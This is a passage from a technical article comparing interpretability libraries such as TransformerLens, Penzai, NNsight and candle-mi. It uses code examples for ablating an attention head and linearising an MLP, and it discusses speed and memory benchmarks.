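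Updates to Hugging Face's library are a broader risk. The maintainers warn in TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a guide for AI coding agents (as of September 2026), that any minor release can break the adapters, since each one depends on how Hugging Face arranges its modules. Some model code also expects functions that Hugging Face removed in version 5, so the bridge adds them back by modifying Hugging Face's classes in memory. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.compat module*, these changes affect every model loaded later in the same session, so an error in one could affect unrelated work.

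The maintainers are supporting two systems. The 3.x series had reached at least version 3.6.0 by October 2026 and still included `HookedTransformer`, which the September guide describes as being in maintenance mode. Contributors who change its behaviour must make the matching change in the bridge. They must also take extra care, because the maintainers have disabled the end-to-end tests for `HookedTransformer`.

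Larson's announcement says the maintainers intend to remove `HookedTransformer` but have yet to make this official, while the warning on TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says the next major version will remove it. The old hook names may disappear at the same time. For now, the migration guide sets no hard deadline for projects whose models `HookedTransformer` already supports.

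## The same experiment in each system, and what the design choices cost

We can compare the systems with one small experiment, which sets one attention head's output to zero and checks how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the positions in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If zeroing the head halves p at every position, the loss rises by ln 2, or about 0.69.

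Head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small is a good candidate for removal. It is one of the induction heads in Redwood's indirect object circuit, so removing it should affect the model's predictions on text with repeated phrases. In the code below, `tokens` holds such a text.

### Zeroing one head

In the old TransformerLens, the whole experiment is:

```
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")

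def zero_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 5] = 0
    return z

before = model(tokens, return_type="loss")
after = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, return_type="loss",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", zero_head)])
change = after - before
```

The model can return the loss directly, an option that the demo notebook from TransformerLens explains. With `TransformerBridge`, only the loading code changes:

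```
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)
```

The rest can stay, since TransformerLens' migration guide lists `run_with_hooks` among the functions that need no changes. The last line gives `hook_z` a separate dimension for heads. If the heads' averages were concatenated into 768 numbers, `z[:, :, 5] = 0` would zero one number instead of the 64 that belong to head 5, and Python would raise no error.

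The two versions can still give different answers, because `HookedTransformer` keeps the effect of the head's value bias in the layer's output bias, where the hook can't remove it. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` without arguments makes the bridge behave the same way.

Garçon serves Anthropic's own models, so "head 5 in layer 5" means a different head there. The note by Elhage and colleagues shows how to zero a neuron but not a head, so part of this code is guesswork:

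```
# pseudocode: the probe point's name and shape are guesses
def zero_head(save_ctx, z):
    z[:, :, 5] = 0
    return z

point = rmodel.probe_points["layers.5.attn.head_averages"]
before = loss(rmodel.forward(tokens), tokens)
after = loss(
    rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[point.probe(zero_head)]),
    tokens)
```

Here `loss` is a short function that the user writes, because `forward` returns logits. With a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's, the logits for 1,000 tokens are 100 MB at 2 bytes per logit, and they all cross the network to compute a single loss value. A large model might also split a layer's heads across several GPUs. If each process ran `zero_head` on its own share, index 5 would remove a different head on every GPU. The note doesn't specify whether Garçon gathers the heads first.

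Redwood published no description of rust_circuit's commands, so only the idea is certain:

```
# pseudocode throughout
head   = find(graph, "layer 5, head 5")
edited = replace(graph, head, zeros_like(head))
change = evaluate(edited, tokens) - evaluate(graph, tokens)
```

The graph can end with the loss, as it did in Redwood's experiments on induction, so evaluating it needs no separate loss function.

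Penzai doesn't come with a converter for GPT-2, so `model` has to be something it can load, such as a Pythia model. A head's weighted average is zero if all its attention weights are zero, so the new layer can go right after the softmax:

```
# loss() is again the user's own function
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class ZeroHead(pz.nn.Layer):
    keep: pz.nx.NamedArray

    def __call__(self, pattern, **side_inputs):
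        return pz.nx.nmap(jnp.multiply)(pattern, self.keep)

patched = (
    pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
    .pick_nth_selected(5)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
    .insert_after(ZeroHead(keep))
)
change = loss(patched(tokens), tokens) - loss(model(tokens), tokens)
```

The array `keep` has one axis, `heads`, with a 0 for head 5 and a 1 for every other head. Penzai's *model_rewiring* page also lists a ready-made layer, `KnockOutAttentionHeads`, but it performs the ablation from the Gemma notebook, which redirects heads instead of zeroing them and would give a different change in loss.

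### Five choices compared

| | Who writes the model code | Intervention | Where state lives | Where it runs | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garçon | Anthropic, for its own models | A function | Save contexts on the server | Anthropic's cluster | It is the original |
| `HookedTransformer` | TransformerLens' maintainers | A function | Hooks on the model object | The user's process | Same predictions, but some activations differ by default |
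| rust_circuit | Redwood or the user, as a graph | An edited graph | Probably the graph itself | The user's machine | Same output, divided into finer parts |
| Penzai | Google DeepMind, in JAX | An edited copy of the model | Variables inside the model | The user's accelerators | Same if the converter is correct |
| `TransformerBridge` | Hugging Face, except GPT-2's attention | A function | Hooks on the wrapper | The user's process | Same up to rounding, unless the user turns on weight processing |

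A hook function is quick to write, but the model's printed structure doesn't show that it is active. If the user adds `zero_head` with `add_hook` and forgets to remove it, it also affects the run that was meant to be normal. `before` and `after` then come out equal, so a head that matters appears to do nothing. Penzai avoids this mistake because `model` never changes.

Testing many heads by editing the model can require repeated compilation, because JAX compiles a program for each model structure. A model with the new layer in block 5 has a different structure from one with it in block 6, so testing every head in a 12-layer model takes 12 compilations. The user can avoid this by inserting `ZeroHead` into every block at the start, with `keep` set to all ones, and then changing only the values in `keep`. The structure stays the same, so one compilation covers every head. Hooks in ordinary PyTorch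 don't require recompilation.

The hardware differences are smaller than they once seemed. In 2024, Johnson wrote that TransformerLens supported neither efficient text generation nor computation on several devices. The second claim was probably too strong, since the migration guide lists `n_devices` among the old loader's options. Penzai can also run on modest hardware. Its Gemma 7B notebook has a version for a smaller model that, according to Penzai's *induction heads* page, should work on Colab's T4 GPU, though the induction heads are in different places in the two models.

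### Replacing an MLP with a linear approximation

Zeroing a head takes about a dozen lines of code in any of these systems. Penzai's Gemma notebook includes a harder experiment, which replaces an MLP, f, with its linear approximation around a fixed input a, f(a) + f′(a)(b − a), where b is the current input.

In Penzai, the replacement is a layer that contains the original MLP:

```
# pseudocode: this combination of parts is untested
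@pz.pytree_dataclass
class LinearMLP(pz.nn.Layer):
    mlp: pz.nn.Layer
    a: pz.nx.NamedArray

    def __call__(self, b, **side_inputs):
        f = lambda x: self.mlp(x, **side_inputs)
        f_a, change = jax.jvp(f, (self.a,), (b - self.a,))
        return f_a + change

patched = (
    pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(TransformerFeedForward)
    .pick_nth_selected(5)
    .apply(lambda mlp: LinearMLP(mlp, a))
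)
```

The user saves `a` from an earlier run. Penzai also has a ready-made version, `LinearizeAndAdjust`, which takes care of choosing the two inputs.

A hook at the MLP's output receives the finished result, f(b), which isn't needed here. Output hooks are good for replacements that don't depend on how the MLP works. For example, in a tutorial from Tuned Lens, one hook overwrites an MLP's output with zeros and another with the output from a different text. To linearise the MLP, the hook would need b, which a second hook has to save, and it would have to call the MLP again. In `HookedTransformer`, this second call also runs any hooks inside the MLP, so it can overwrite cached neuron values with the ones for a.

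For GPT-2 there is a shortcut. Its MLP consists of a linear layer, a nonlinear function g that acts on each neuron separately, and another linear layer, so only g needs an approximation. Write h_a and h_b for a neuron's value before g on the two inputs. The neuron's output becomes

```
g(h_a) + g'(h_a)(h_b − h_a)
```

and two hooks, one on each side of g, can compute this without running the MLP again. To check it, let the linear layers multiply by 2 and by 3 and let g square its input, so that f(x) = 3(2x)² = 12x². With a = 1 and b = 2, h_a is 2 and h_b is 4. The formula gives 4 + 4 × 2 = 12, and the last layer turns this into 36. Linearising the whole MLP at once also gives 12 + 24 × 1 = 36. (The exact value is 48.) Elhage and colleagues use probe points on both sides of the nonlinear function in their examples, so the shortcut should work in Garçon too.

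So the experiment can be done with hooks on GPT-2, but only because someone has worked out the formula for that kind of MLP. Gemma's MLPs multiply two branches together and need a different formula, and attention layers need another. `LinearMLP` works on all of them without changes because JAX computes the derivative.

The difference is between hooks and editing, and PyTorch users can also edit models. They can replace a module with a new one, as fine-tuning libraries do. But this changes the only copy of the model, so the user has to restore the old module before measuring anything else.

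### NNsight and pyvene

NNsight and pyvene both intervene on existing PyTorch models, including ones that aren't transformers. In NNsight, the user writes what look like ordinary assignments inside a `with` block:

```
# pseudocode: a published example, adapted to GPT-2's names
with model.trace(tokens):
    z = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj.input
    z[:, :, 320:384] = 0
    out = model.output.save()
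```

The model is Hugging Face's GPT-2, so the user must know its module names and that head 5 occupies columns 320 to 383. NNsight adds the assignments to the model's computation as a graph when the block ends, rather than running them when Python reaches them. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use layer 8's output to change layer 5 in the same forward pass. If the user adds `remote=True`, the block runs on NDIF instead of the user's machine.

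Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B for their own example. They set three MLP neurons in layer 16 to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the", which makes it produce "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code in NNsight and six with PyTorch hooks.

Pyvene's schemas can also describe trainable interventions, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes. An optimiser learns part of such an intervention, such as which direction in an activation to swap between two inputs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say pyvene can run on top of NNsight.

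Both libraries depend on code that other people can change. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that from version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, layers in Llama and Qwen models returned a tensor instead of a tuple, and that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Researchers had written `output[0]` to take the activation out of the tuple. On a tensor, `output[0]` instead takes the first text in the batch, and the code may well keep running.

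Dumas wrote nnterp to give NNsight the same names for every model and to catch this kind of error. When a model loads, the library checks that activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights add to 1, and that interventions change the output. These checks caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs could get past them. Access to attention patterns is the most fragile part because it relies on a variable name inside Hugging Face's code and requires the slower attention implementation.

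Reward models are another reason to build on the original code. They score a whole answer with one number instead of predicting the next token, so they have no unembedding. *reward-lens* (2026) introduces a library for studying them and explains that TransformerLens' main functions all assume an unembedding. The library builds on Hugging Face's models instead. It needed its own hook code, but it can load almost any uploaded reward model.

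### Speed and memory

Most published comparisons with TransformerLens come from people who built a competing tool. In the 2025 version of their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed several libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The patching test used 32 of Redwood's indirect object sentences. In seconds:

| | TransformerLens | pyvene | NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load GPT-2 XL | 9.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
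| Load Gemma 7B | 21.6 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Load Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Patch GPT-2 XL | 0.205 | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Patch Gemma 7B | 0.208 | 0.222 | 0.227 |
| Patch Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.348 | 0.335 |

They attribute the slow loading to weight conversion, and conclude that patching times are comparable and that researchers should choose a library on other grounds. That conclusion is fair for the two larger models, where TransformerLens was slightly faster than NNsight. On GPT-2 XL, however, TransformerLens took almost three times as long, which they don't discuss. The extra 15 seconds of loading matter little in a long session, but matter more to someone who loads many models.

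Dumas cites this analysis as evidence that NNsight uses less memory than TransformerLens, but the library comparison contains only times. In *TDHook*, Poupart (2025) measured memory on a 40 GB slice of an A100. He compared his library, also called TDHook, with several others on the introductory tasks in their documentation, which for TransformerLens meant caching activations. TransformerLens used extra memory during setup, when it converts the model, and scaled poorly with model size. Poupart reports the results as ratios to TDHook's, and notes that TDHook couldn't reproduce the caching task exactly because TransformerLens modifies the model.

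The gap in speed is largest when a model generates text. *vLLM-Lens* describes a plugin that reads and changes activations while vLLM, a fast text-generation engine, is running. On a single GPU, the developers had OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, complete 1,000 prompts while they saved the residual stream at one layer. Their plugin was 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version, and 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's library with hooks. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations.

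The first and last of these figures imply that TransformerLens took about five and a half times as long as plain hooks on Hugging Face's model. Most of the rest of the gap comes from vLLM, which is fast with or without interpretability code. The developers acknowledge they tuned their plugin on the same cluster they used for the test. They don't say which version of TransformerLens they used, so the result may not apply to the bridge. In a provisional test, an unreleased version of NNsight matched the plugin on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

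The plugin also runs models that the older tools can't easily handle. It tested three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines with four H100s each. But it works only with the residual stream, so it can't zero a head unless the user adds a hook. The developers say they are working on a Garçon-style interface.

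Interp-engine, a newer engine, combines vLLM's speed with finer access to model internals (Lin 2026, *Introducing*). The interpretability site Neuronpedia built it for its own services and released it in August. It offers 34 standard hook points across architectures. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but gives no figure for TransformerLens. His team also compared its outputs for more than 50 models with those of other engines and found several errors in the others.

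### When rewriting still pays

A wrapper can only expose what the original code computes, so even the bridge contains its own attention code for GPT-2. Rewriting is also the practical choice when the original code doesn't run in the researcher's programming language.

candle-mi is a current example. It is a library for Rust, a compiled language, and reimplements Llama, Gemma, Mistral and other models with hook points built in. Its developers wanted to repeat published experiments on a consumer graphics card, an RTX 5060 Ti with 16 GB of memory. On that card, Llama 3.2 1B loads in about 2 seconds, and a run that reads off the model's prediction at every layer takes about 112 milliseconds. They have also repeated one of Anthropic's experiments on how a model plans rhymes, using the same small Llama model.

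Because candle-mi controls the model code, it can make hook points part of the language's type system. The attention pattern in layer 5 is `HookPoint::AttnPattern(5)`, and a misspelling stops the program from compiling. In TransformerLens, a hook point's name is a string, which Python can't check until the program runs.

They also left out the cache of keys and values that normally speeds up text generation. The model therefore processes the whole text again at each step, and an intervention applies again to every position. Writing 100 tokens after a 100-token prompt means processing 14,950 positions instead of 199. According to the documentation, repeated steering fixed two more rhyming couplets out of 15, compared with one more when the model kept its cache. A difference of one couplet is weak evidence that the extra computation is worthwhile.

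Two other claims in the documentation need correcting. The first is that models of about 7 billion parameters fit in 16 GB at 32-bit precision. Their weights alone would need 28 GB, or 14 GB at 16 bits. The second is that, as far as the developers know, no other interpretability toolkit has hook points for recurrent models, which carry a running state from token to token. candle-mi does provide hooks for the state of RWKV, one such model, but TransformerLens has experimental support for Mamba, and NNsight works on any PyTorch network. The developers also expect Rust to be faster and use less memory than Python, but they publish no timings against TransformerLens. Their library does show that a small project can still rewrite models for hardware its users own.
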